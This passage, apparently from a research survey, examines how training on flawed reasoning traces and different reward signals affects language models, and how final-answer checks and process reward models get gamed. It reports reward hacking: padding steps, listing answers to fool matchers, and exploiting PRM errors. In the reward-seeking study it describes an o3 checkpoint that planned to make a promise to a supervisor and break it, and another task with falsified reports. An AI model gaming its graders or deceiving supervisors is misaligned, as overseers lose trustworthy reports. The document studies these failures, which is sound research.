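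*From Weeks to Hours* (2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which a teacher model writes a large pool of traces, language models select the difficult and varied ones, and developers train on the selection to see whether it helps. This can take weeks, and none of it tests whether the steps are correct. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Korean company Naver, lists filters for language and quality. Its only specific check on reasoning data is whether a program could verify the final answer, which is weaker than checking that the answer is right.

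A model can also supply its own traces. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started from ten worked examples and a large set of problems with known answers, and repeated this loop:

1. The model writes a trace and an answer for each problem.
2. A program keeps the traces that end in the right answer.
3. For each failed problem, the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes a trace that leads to it. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization. They delete the hint before training, as if the model had found the solution unaided.
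4. They fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and the tuned model starts the next round.

Without the hints, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because it gets no training signal from the ones it fails. Zelikman and colleagues point out that STaR is close to RL with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With STaR, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, scored 72.5 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. A model 30 times larger, trained to answer directly, scored 73.0 per cent.

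Zelikman and colleagues assumed that traces with right answers are better than traces with wrong ones, and saw it as an advantage that nobody had to check the reasoning. But CommonsenseQA questions have five choices, so a blind guess passes the filter one time in five. Rationalization makes this worse, because a model given the answer that the pens cost 8 dollars can write 12 − 4 = 8 as easily as the proper solution.

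| Source of traces | Usual check | Would 12 − 4 = 8 get in? |
|---|---|---|
| People | Every step, by people | Probably not |
| A stronger model | Final answer, difficulty, variety | Yes |
| The model itself | Final answer | Yes |
| A program that solves the problem | Every step, by construction | No |

Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with correct answers from each of two teacher models and found fundamental flaws in four of one model's traces and two of the other's. In one flawed trace, the teacher had to count the ways to choose four courses from six, including English and at least one mathematics course. It counted the wrong combinations in two of its three cases, but each case happened to give 3, so the total of 9 was correct.

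### Training on wrong answers

If flawed traces get through anyway, how much does the answer filter do? To find out, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions to each training problem and sorted them by final answer. They then fine-tuned smaller models on right-answer traces, wrong-answer traces or human solutions. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, as the percentage of test problems answered correctly:

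| Training traces | MATH | GSM8K | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17 | 29 | – |
| Teacher's, right answer | 23 | 38 | 36 |
| Teacher's, wrong answer | 19 | 40 | 16 |

Training on the teacher's wrong-answer traces produced better results than training on correct human solutions on both sets of word problems. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach an exact target, filtering the traces more than doubled accuracy.

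Style is part of the explanation. At the start of training, the human solutions were much less predictable to the student than the teacher's, with a loss of 0.86 against 0.57. When the teacher rephrased the human solutions without changing their content, accuracy on MATH rose from 17 to 20 per cent for the small student and from 30 to 37 per cent for a 9-billion-parameter one. The rephrased solutions were the best of all the training sets for the larger student. Comparing human and machine traces therefore provides little evidence about correctness unless the style is the same.

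A wrong answer also often comes from one slip in an otherwise good solution. To test this, Chandra and colleagues asked the teacher for traces that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and substituted them for traces in the right-answer set. Replacing a quarter of the traces lowered accuracy on MATH from 23 to 18 per cent. Replacing all of them lowered it to 8 per cent, below the student's 12 per cent without fine-tuning.

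The effect was smaller in another comparison. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter student trained on a weaker teacher's traces scored 53.5 per cent when the traces had right answers, 50.3 per cent when they had wrong answers and 50.0 per cent when they were unfiltered.

None of this isolates the effect of a trace's soundness, since a trace can reach the right answer through unsound steps or the wrong answer through mostly sound ones. Isolating that effect requires problems where a program can check every step.

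### Mazes with somebody else's working

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces record the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored and a closed list of cells it has finished with. Each cell's total is the number of steps from the start plus the horizontal and vertical distance to the goal. A* repeatedly moves the open cell with the lowest total to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list, stopping when it closes the goal. For example, the trace line "create 5 7 c3 c9" adds the cell at (5, 7) to the open list, and records that it is 3 steps from the start and at least 9 from the goal.

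The trace checker replays these operations on its own two lists. A trace can be thousands of tokens long, but the checker rejects it if even one operation enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent or closes a cell that was never open. It also rejects the trace if the path in the answer differs from the one the search found.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models saw the correct trace for each maze. Others saw swapped traces, in which each maze came with the search log of a different maze, followed by the right path for its own. A third group saw only the path. One training set used Wilson's algorithm, which makes mazes without loops, and the other scattered walls at random. The table gives the percentage of test mazes solved:

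| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no trace | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

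Kruskal's algorithm and depth-first search also make mazes without loops, while the drunkard's walk makes open caves. On familiar mazes, swapped traces worked slightly better than correct ones for the Wilson models and far better for the random-wall models. They usually worked better on unfamiliar mazes too. Repeating the random-wall experiment with different starting weights gave the same ordering.

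When the Wilson model with correct traces solved a Wilson maze, its trace was valid 97.7 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for the random-wall model was 81.1 per cent. The models with swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues emphasise that 97.7 per cent falls short of 100, but it is a high score for such a strict check, and it comes entirely from training on correct traces.

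It is unclear why an irrelevant search log should help. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that consistency matters more than correctness, because models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces did worse than models trained on either kind alone. Extra tokens may also let a model compute something it doesn't write down. Puduppully and colleagues mention earlier work in which meaningless filler tokens replaced the reasoning on one artificial task with little loss in performance, though filler did not work for reasoning whose steps have to happen in order.

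The result also seems to depend on starting from an untrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes:

| Traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

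The paper presents this as support for its main findings, and training on swapped traces greatly improved on the untuned model. But training on correct traces worked better on every kind of maze, by 23 points on depth-first mazes, and training on swapped traces was worse than training without traces on four of the five kinds. Since developers normally fine-tune pretrained models, this table is probably the better guide to practice.

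### Questions about a short text

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) also used pretrained models, this time to answer questions about a text. One of their datasets, CoTemp QA, contains questions such as who else employed a man while he worked for a certain university. Correct and incorrect traces both end in the right answer, but a correct trace names the relation between the two periods ("during") and quotes the fact that gives the answer, whereas an incorrect one names the wrong relation and quotes an irrelevant fact.

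Llama-3.1-8B reached an answer accuracy of 82.02 per cent on CoTemp QA after training on correct traces and 79.30 per cent after training on incorrect ones. The gap was much wider in the traces it wrote, where it named the right relation 60 per cent of the time after training on correct traces and 22 per cent after training on incorrect ones. It quoted the right fact 81 and 75 per cent of the time, respectively. The 75 per cent is strangely high for a model that had learned from irrelevant facts, so that measure may be too lenient.

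The order of the methods changes from one dataset and model to the next:

| Dataset and model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |
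| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |

MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI contains small reading puzzles. Correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven rows, but training without traces came first in three, which suggests that these questions hardly require written reasoning. The traces are also only two sentences long, and a model that can find the answer in the text may learn to recite the template first. For example, after training on incorrect traces, the smaller Llama model quoted a fact about an air force college in 1959 and then correctly named a museum where the man had worked in the 1960s.

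Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate traces for CoTemp QA. Each person saw one of four kinds: long traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or the correct two-sentence traces. On whether the reasoning helped readers understand the model's conclusion, the R1 traces scored 3.31 out of 5, the summaries 4.53, the explanations 4.29 and the correct traces 4.86. Readers also found the R1 traces by far the most demanding, rating them 4.65, compared with 2.31 for the correct traces.

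Yet R1 traces gave the highest answer accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B, while the correct two-sentence traces gave the lowest. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should design the text a model learns from separately from the text its users read. However, the two kinds of trace differ in length as well as in correctness, and they kept R1 traces only when the answer was right, without checking the steps. The ratings therefore show that people prefer short, orderly reasoning, but the results don't establish that training on sound reasoning lowers accuracy.

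*Position* (2025), an essay from the same research group, uses these results to argue against treating intermediate tokens as thoughts. This is a reasonable warning about how to read traces, but whether a trace's correctness affects learning is a separate question, and the group's later study gives a different answer to it.

### Longer problems need correct traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on iGSM, the synthetic word problems in which a program can check every dependency. The training problems took up to 15 operations to solve, and the harder test problems took 20 to 23. The models differed only in the trace that accompanied each problem. One condition used swapped traces, as in the mazes. In another, Puduppully and colleagues took the opening sentences of each trace and shuffled all their tokens into an unreadable block, leaving the rest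 intact. Answer accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All shuffled | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

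Beyond the training range, the models with swapped traces or no trace did little better than always answering 0. That strategy would score about 15 per cent, because all the arithmetic is modulo 23 and a zero anywhere in a product makes the whole product 0.

Averaged over all problems of up to 15 operations, the swapped model still got 82 per cent right, but the model with no trace got 88 per cent. Most of these problems are short, and the swapped model solved nearly all of those with up to four operations but only 30 per cent of those with eleven. The swapped traces added nothing here, and the model got its right answers without relying on them.

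Shuffling the first 10 per cent of sentences did no measurable harm, although none of the resulting traces passed the checker. About four fifths of each trace was still in order, and the shuffled block still contained the right names and values, which helps explain how a trace can fail a strict check and still provide most of the training benefit.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest a reason why swapped traces worked for mazes but failed for word problems. An unfamiliar kind of maze changes the layout within a grid of the same size, while a longer word problem needs more calculations in sequence. A model can do only so much calculation in one pass, so beyond some length it has to write down intermediate results for the right problem.

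Even training on clean traces didn't keep the model's reasoning valid as problems got longer. At 15 operations, 20 of the clean model's 4,047 right answers (0.5 per cent) had an invalid trace. This rose to 256 of 3,410 (7.5 per cent) at 20 operations and 750 of 2,376 (31.6 per cent) at 23. None of those 750 traces contained an arithmetic error, but 352 broke the expected format and 377 used the wrong quantity in a step. Usually the wrong quantity happened to give the same value as the right one, or the model later multiplied the result by zero. These problems used arithmetic modulo 23, where such coincidences are more common than in ordinary arithmetic, so the rate of lucky answers might be lower elsewhere.

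Two clean runs with the same recipe differed by ten points in accuracy at 23 operations, but in both, about 68 per cent of right answers had valid traces. Doubling the training raised that share only to 71 per cent. The maze models showed a similar decline. Valmeekam and colleagues trained one on searches of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. In that range, 88 per cent of its correct paths had a valid trace, compared with 52 per cent for searches of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

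The title of Puduppully and colleagues' paper, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, describes a real issue, but on long problems a correct answer was still much more likely after a valid trace. Their counts for problems with 23 operations imply that the answer was right after 94 per cent of valid traces and 32 per cent of invalid ones.

The models also copied features of the traces that had nothing to do with soundness. Clean traces calculate only what the question requires, and on 15-operation problems 99.9 per cent of the clean model's traces did the same. When Puduppully and colleagues trained on valid traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40 per cent of the resulting traces kept to what was required. A model can therefore produce concise reasoning by imitating concise examples, without any planning.

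### Errors that later RL repairs

Few developers stop after SFT. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested whether bad traces still matter once final-answer RL follows. They used OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and corrupted GSM8K's human solutions with six kinds of error that they had seen in the model's own work:

- a wrong result for a calculation
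- a random number from nowhere
- the wrong operation, such as multiplying instead of dividing
- a number from the problem used in the wrong place
- an unnecessary extra step
- a missing step

A program inserted the error in the first or last equation and carried it through to the end. In the pens problem, using the wrong operation in the first equation would turn 12 / 3 = 4 and 4 × 2 = 8 into 12 × 3 = 36 and 36 × 2 = 72. Misra and colleagues also made versions in which a wrong trace led to the right answer or a right trace led to a wrong answer. They varied the share of corrupted solutions from 10 to 100 per cent, which gave them 361 training sets, including the clean one.

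After SFT alone, the model solved 43.6 per cent of test problems in at least one of two attempts when the training solutions were clean, and an average of 13.8 per cent when all of them were corrupt. GRPO with the correct answers then brought every version to about 60 per cent. The worst version finished 1.8 points below the one that started from clean solutions.

The model needed little from SFT. Misra and colleagues fine-tuned it on eight three-line examples of false addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After GRPO, it reached 69.3 per cent, compared with 60.7 per cent after SFT on the full clean set and 35.0 per cent with no SFT. They conclude that SFT teaches form and RL teaches function. Kim and colleagues divided the work between SFT and RL in the same way in their chess experiment.

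Some of these differences may be misleading. Training on eight examples of correct addition led to a score of only 60.9 per cent, but there is no obvious reason why false sums should work better, so the gap is probably due to chance. The scoring also accepted answers only in an exact format, and the model without SFT had been given no examples of it. That model solved 80 per cent of the problems when allowed 32 attempts at each, so part of its low score reflects formatting rather than reasoning.

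More importantly, Misra and colleagues measured only answers. "Restores reasoning" in their title means that accuracy recovered, and a model could recover it while its traces stayed unsound. The maze experiments include the missing measurement, because Valmeekam and colleagues also applied GRPO and checked the traces afterwards. Each model in this table is tested on the kind of maze it trained on:

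| Traces used in SFT | Mazes solved, before and after GRPO | Valid traces among solved mazes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct | 79.9 → 89.6 | 97.1 → 98.2 |
| Wilson, half swapped | 61.8 → 87.9 | 81.2 → 73.6 |
| Wilson, three quarters swapped | 60.0 → 91.2 | 30.3 → 13.2 |
| Wilson, all swapped | 83.3 → 99.5 | 0 → 0 |
| Random walls, correct | 56.2 → 89.1 | 81.1 → 43.4 |

The two partly swapped models had a tenth as much SFT data as the others. GRPO improved the answers in every row but never repaired a corrupted trace. It also nearly halved the share of valid traces for the random-wall model that had started from correct traces. This fits the selection argument for final-answer reward, since these models could solve mazes with an irrelevant trace. On GSM8K, where the steps contribute more to the answer, GRPO might well have repaired some of the reasoning, but nobody has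 measured this in that experiment.

### What checking the traces buys

*VeriCoT* (2025) checks ordinary written reasoning with formal logic and then fine-tunes a model on the traces that pass. Supervised fine-tuning on these traces gave about 3 per cent higher answer accuracy than fine-tuning on randomly chosen ones, which the paper attributes to passing traces being more likely to have the right answer. The check thus served mainly as a substitute for an answer key. This is useful where there is no key, but it doesn't show that sound steps improved the trained model. Further training on pairs of passing and failing traces increased the pass rate of new traces by 4.3 percentage points, from roughly 23 to 28 per cent.

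*LogicTrack* (2026) used solver-checked traces in which the model backtracks from bad steps. SFT on these traces improved step validity but left most of the problem unsolved. The step-validity score rose from 32.1 to 39.2 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and by about three points each for a Mistral and a Qwen model.

Training on verified traces therefore mainly makes a model's own traces sounder, and it raises accuracy only under some conditions. Accuracy clearly improved on Countdown, on the long iGSM problems and with the pretrained maze model. The clearest explanation, from iGSM, is that the model needed its written steps to reach the answer. On short problems and simple questions about a text, correct traces made little consistent difference to the answers. Style can also matter more than correctness, so a developer may gain more accuracy by rephrasing human solutions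 than by removing the last few errors from a teacher model's solutions.

A developer who cares only about accuracy and plans to run RL afterwards can probably tolerate many flawed traces, at least with small models and grade-school problems. A developer who wants to rely on the reasoning can't tolerate as many, because the maze models trained entirely on swapped traces never learned to write valid ones, even after RL. That developer would also have to keep checking the model's reasoning after SFT, since soundness declined on problems longer than those in training and final-answer RL sometimes reduced it further.

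## How can each training signal be gamed?

Reward hacking is possible wherever a check covers less than the developer wants. A final-answer check covers only the answer, so it rewards any accepted answer, however the model reached it. A process reward model (PRM) checks the steps, but it makes mistakes that the model can learn to exploit. Imitation gives the model no reward to maximize, but a filter selects the examples, and the model learns to copy any flaws the filter missed.

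### Guesses and loose matchers

The simplest way to earn a final-answer reward without reasoning is to guess. Suppose a model can't solve a problem and guesses in all eight attempts of a GRPO group. At least one guess will be right 99.6 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, 83 per cent of the time with five choices, and 0.8 per cent of the time when the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999. If exactly one of the eight attempts is right, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 and reinforces whatever the model wrote before the answer.

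Over many problems, the updates from lucky guesses largely cancel, because one blind guess is as good as another. But a model can learn to guess habitually if guessing earns more reward than working through the problem. On a question with five choices, for example, the reward favours guessing if the model's reasoning finds the right answer 10 per cent of the time and a guess finds it 20 per cent of the time. Giving a reward of 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know" also encourages guessing, because a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining. To discourage guessing, developers can use problems with open-ended answers or penalise errors. If a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1, guessing beats abstaining on average only when the guess is right more than half the time.

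The answer matcher is another weak point. It has to find the answer in the text and check whether it equals the one in the key. A strict matcher might reject "8.00" when the key has 8, while a loose one might accept "the price is 4, 8 or 24 dollars" because it contains an 8.

A false rejection does little harm to training. If four attempts are right and the matcher rejects one for its format, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58, so the model soon learns the accepted format, though the higher score can be mistaken for better reasoning. A false acceptance is more serious because the model can earn full marks on problems it can't solve by listing every plausible price. GRPO reinforces listing more strongly when other successes are rarer.

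*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* documents a loophole of this kind in logic puzzles. Models had to study examples and write a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR stopped looking for rules and listed each train's label, which the verifier accepted. The paper attributes this to reward hacking rather than a failure to understand the task. A verifier that also tested the answer on trains outside the examples would reject such a list.

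Even a perfect matcher would reward a bad method that produces a right answer, such as one that relies on miracle steps. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* tested several reward designs on two problems with a single best solution: scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Scores rose, but often because training had strengthened superficial heuristics.

Many tasks have no short answer to match, so developers have a language model judge the response. Yang and colleagues point out that the judge's scores are still proxies, and that rewards are easier to exploit when they rest less on independent evidence. Developers can patch a program that compares two numbers once someone spots a flaw, but a learned judge has an unknown number of flaws that nobody can list by reading its code.

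### When the model aims at the grader

None of these hacks requires the model to know that a grader exists. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would score well and acts on it. A boat-racing agent that earned points by spinning in circles was hacking its reward, though it had no concept of reward. A coding model that could cheat on its tests but refrains because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking without hacking.

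That second model is hard to identify because it behaves exactly as its developers wanted. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to expose it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one set, OpenAI's automatic code grader scores one style of Python higher, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the two styles swapped. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behaved, so neither copy had any behaviour to imitate.

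Simply putting the grader's preference in the prompt works badly, because capable models may recognise a test and choose what they think the evaluator wants. Giving the model only one party's preference also failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. Telling the model that the two parties want opposite things prevents it from assuming that they agree.

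The measure compares how often the two copies show a feature f, such as double quotes:

gap = logit(rate when the grader wants f) − logit(rate when the grader wants the opposite)

where logit(R) = log(R / (1 − R)). In both cases the other party wants the reverse of what the grader wants. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Logits keep the measure from flattening out when a rate is already close to 0 or 100 per cent.

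Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

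They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from early to late checkpoints, while conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and a task about promises, but mixed on ordinary agentic coding and coding combined with ethical dilemmas.

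The promise task also tested honesty. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without breaking the promise. This table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

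The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it was given any documents. Documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore changed the rate little, and nearly all the change came from documents saying that it rewards honesty. In one trace, which Højmark and colleagues chose as a clear example, the model wrote that leadership treats broken commitments as failures and that the grader runs unit tests, then wrote that it would make the promise and break it. A second task, which involved falsifying reports, showed the same difference between early and late checkpoints.

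Later checkpoints might recall more of the documents because they absorb them better or reason for longer. Højmark and colleagues found that none of these explanations adequately accounted for the change. But they did not compare o3 with a model trained on step rewards. A model could learn to aim at a PRM in the same way, so the study is evidence about RL with a grader in general. Final-answer reward is the form that o3's developers most visibly used in coding.

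Training a model to reward hack seems to strengthen the tendency. On one coding-style feature, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained with RL to reward hack. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

Closing loopholes does not remove reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets full reward, so training has nothing to penalise. Højmark and colleagues mention inoculation prompting, which narrows the gap between the instructions and the behaviour that is rewarded, but note that it works only partly. More varied training problems may not help either. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why traits spread during RL, which predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, variety favours strategies that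 work on every problem, including reward-seeking.

### The attempt on Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but the effect did not appear.

That result does not show that the o3 finding was wrong. Olmo 3 may have had too little RL, or the wrong kind, to learn the strategy. Or the invented documents may have had too little effect, since Højmark and colleagues found that their models seldom recalled them in some settings. Their measurements also differ widely between models, with 33 points for gpt-oss-120b and 2 for Kimi K2.5. But the failed replication is evidence that RLVR doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking. For now, the evidence for growth during training comes from one company's run, whose checkpoints outsiders can't examine.

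### A learned judge of steps

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 but gave them up, partly because of reward hacking. In its 2025 report, it called hacking inevitable once a learned PRM supplies the reward, and noted that retraining the PRM takes more compute and complicates the whole process. It also found it hard to divide general reasoning into distinct steps and to judge whether each step was right, because labels from models were not good enough and labels from people don't scale. DeepSeek still found PRMs good at ranking finished solutions.

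A PRM that ranks solutions well can still be a bad reward, because RL changes what the model writes. Suppose one trace in a thousand contains a phrase that the PRM wrongly scores at 0.99. A developer who uses the PRM to pick the best of eight solutions will see such a trace in less than 1 per cent of cases. If the same PRM supplies the reward, the phrase gets a large advantage whenever it appears, and training makes it common.

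In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with the product of a process reward model's (PRM's) step scores as the only reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 14.2 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 39.8 per cent after ordinary GRPO on final answers, and 31.2 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 71.1. The 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well on MATH-500 with the PRM reward as with GRPO, scoring 61.0 per cent compared with 61.7. Perhaps a weak model can raise its PRM scores more easily by exploiting the PRM's errors than by solving the problems, while a stronger one can earn high scores by solving them.

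A second PRM, not used in training, revealed the exploitation. Responses from the model trained only on PRM scores averaged 0.51 on the training PRM but 0.03 on the second. Responses from a model trained with Agrawal and colleagues' method averaged 0.20 and 0.14 respectively. Both models reached the right answer less than 2 per cent of the time on these problems, so the first had learned little except how to raise its score on the training PRM. The first model's responses followed a neat step-by-step format and overused stock words.

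### Why adding up step scores pays for padding

The way a developer combines step scores can create a loophole even if every score is reasonable. Because standard RL sums step rewards, a longer trace can earn more simply by having more steps. The table compares four ways of combining the scores:

| Trace | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three good steps, 0.9 each | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
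| Ten trivial steps, 0.8 each | 8.0 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| A bad middle step: 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| The same, with six trivial steps at 0.95 added | 7.8 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.3 |

Summing the step scores gives the ten trivial steps almost three times the reward of the three good ones, and padding lifts the flawed trace far above the good one. Averaging the scores limits the benefit of padding, but padding can still hide the bad step. Multiplying them penalizes padding, but also penalizes a long solution whose steps are all sound. Only taking the minimum keeps the flawed trace at 0.3 no matter how many steps the model adds.

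*Stop Summation* (2025) identifies summing step rewards as the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models (PRMs). Its PURE method values step t at the lowest reward from that step onward, min(r_t, r_(t+1), …, r_T), instead of the sum, r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T. In the paper's experiments, training on sums collapsed almost immediately, while training on minimums performed about as well as final-answer reward after 30 per cent as many training steps. The best model also had checkable answers for a tenth of the problems.

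When a trace is scored by its lowest-scoring step, one mistakenly low score is enough to give a sound trace a bad score. This risk grows with the trace's length, as Lee and colleagues found for PRMs in general. PURE also can't help when the PRM gives every step of a bad argument a high score. Both problems call for an external check on the PRM, and final answers are the easiest one to obtain.

### Ranking wrong answers against each other

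*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) introduced PROGRS, which combines both signals but stops the PRM from rewarding wrong answers as a group. In the paper's example of why this is needed, a model had to maximise (wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. It assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 3/4, but the right answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The PRM still gave the trace 0.736 because the rest of the argument was orderly.

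PROGRS leaves the scores of right answers alone. From each wrong answer's score it subtracts the average score of the wrong answers in the same group, and then it adds the result to the usual advantage:

advantage = final-answer advantage + λ × (PRM score − average PRM score of wrong attempts)

For right answers, the term in brackets is the PRM score. The wrong attempts at the maximisation problem, including this one, averaged 0.643, and subtracting that average reduced this attempt's bonus from 0.736 to 0.093.

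For the pens problem, suppose that λ is 0.5 and the PRM gives these scores:

| Attempt | PRM score | Final answer only | PRM score added directly | PROGRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 3 = 4; 4 × 2 = 8 | 0.9 | +1 | +1.45 | +1.45 |
| 12 − 4 = 8 | 0.4 | +1 | +1.20 | +1.20 |
| 12 × 2 = 24 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.85 | −1.05 |
| 12 / 3 = 4; 4 + 2 = 6 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.95 |

Adding the PRM score directly reduces the penalty on both wrong answers. PROGRS only adjusts the penalties relative to each other, so the attempt with a good first step gets a slightly smaller penalty than the other.

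The PRM score for a trace is itself an average over windows of three steps, with a deduction for uneven scores. If μ is a window's mean and σ its standard deviation, the window earns

0.4 × μ + 0.6 × μ × exp(−2σ / μ)

Three steps that each score 0.7 receive a reward of 0.70, while steps that score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 receive 0.47, even though the mean is the same. One bad step therefore lowers the reward more than it would in a plain average, but padding with steady, high-scoring steps would still raise it.

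Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest MATH problems and compared PROGRS with DAPO, a version of GRPO, using final answers alone. The scores are percentages:

| Training | Attempts per problem | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 8 | 68.4 | 48.8 | 31.3 |
| Final answers only | 16 | 69.7 | 52.0 | 32.0 |
| PROGRS without the subtraction | 8 | 67.8 | 54.0 | 30.8 |
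| PROGRS | 8 | 74.9 | 59.0 | 35.1 |

Without the subtraction, using the process reward model (PRM) made the model slightly worse on MATH-500 than using no PRM. With four attempts per problem, PROGRS scored 74.1 per cent on MATH-500, while four other ways of using the same PRM scored between 60.9 and 65.7 per cent.

A bonus shared by all wrong answers pushes the model, on average, towards giving wrong answers more often. The subtraction in PROGRS removes that push, which is a better reason to expect the gain that Rezaei Ravari and colleagues found than the one they give. They mistakenly argue that the subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces noise. That would be true if they subtracted a constant from every attempt, but they subtract only from the wrong ones.

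With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS scored higher than an outcome-only run on MATH-500 (81.5 per cent against 77.3) but lower on AMC 2023 (57.0 against 66.0). The comparisons give both runs the same number of attempts but don't count the compute used to run the process reward model, which can substantially increase the total.

### Using the PRM only when every attempt fails

VeriGate, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, limits the use of the PRM more strictly. The PRM supplies the signal only when every attempt in a group fails and GRPO would therefore learn nothing from the reward. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training is ordinary GRPO, and if all the answers are right, the PRM stays off. Groups with no right answers are common on hard problems. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 46 per cent of MATH problems and 83 per cent of DAPO-MATH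 problems, and one pass of GRPO training lowered these figures only to 40 and 78 per cent.

In such a group, each step j of attempt i gets the sum of its own PRM score and all later ones, which VeriGate then normalises across all steps of all attempts:

c_ij = r_ij + r_i(j+1) + … + r_iS

advantage = (c_ij − mean of c) / standard deviation of c

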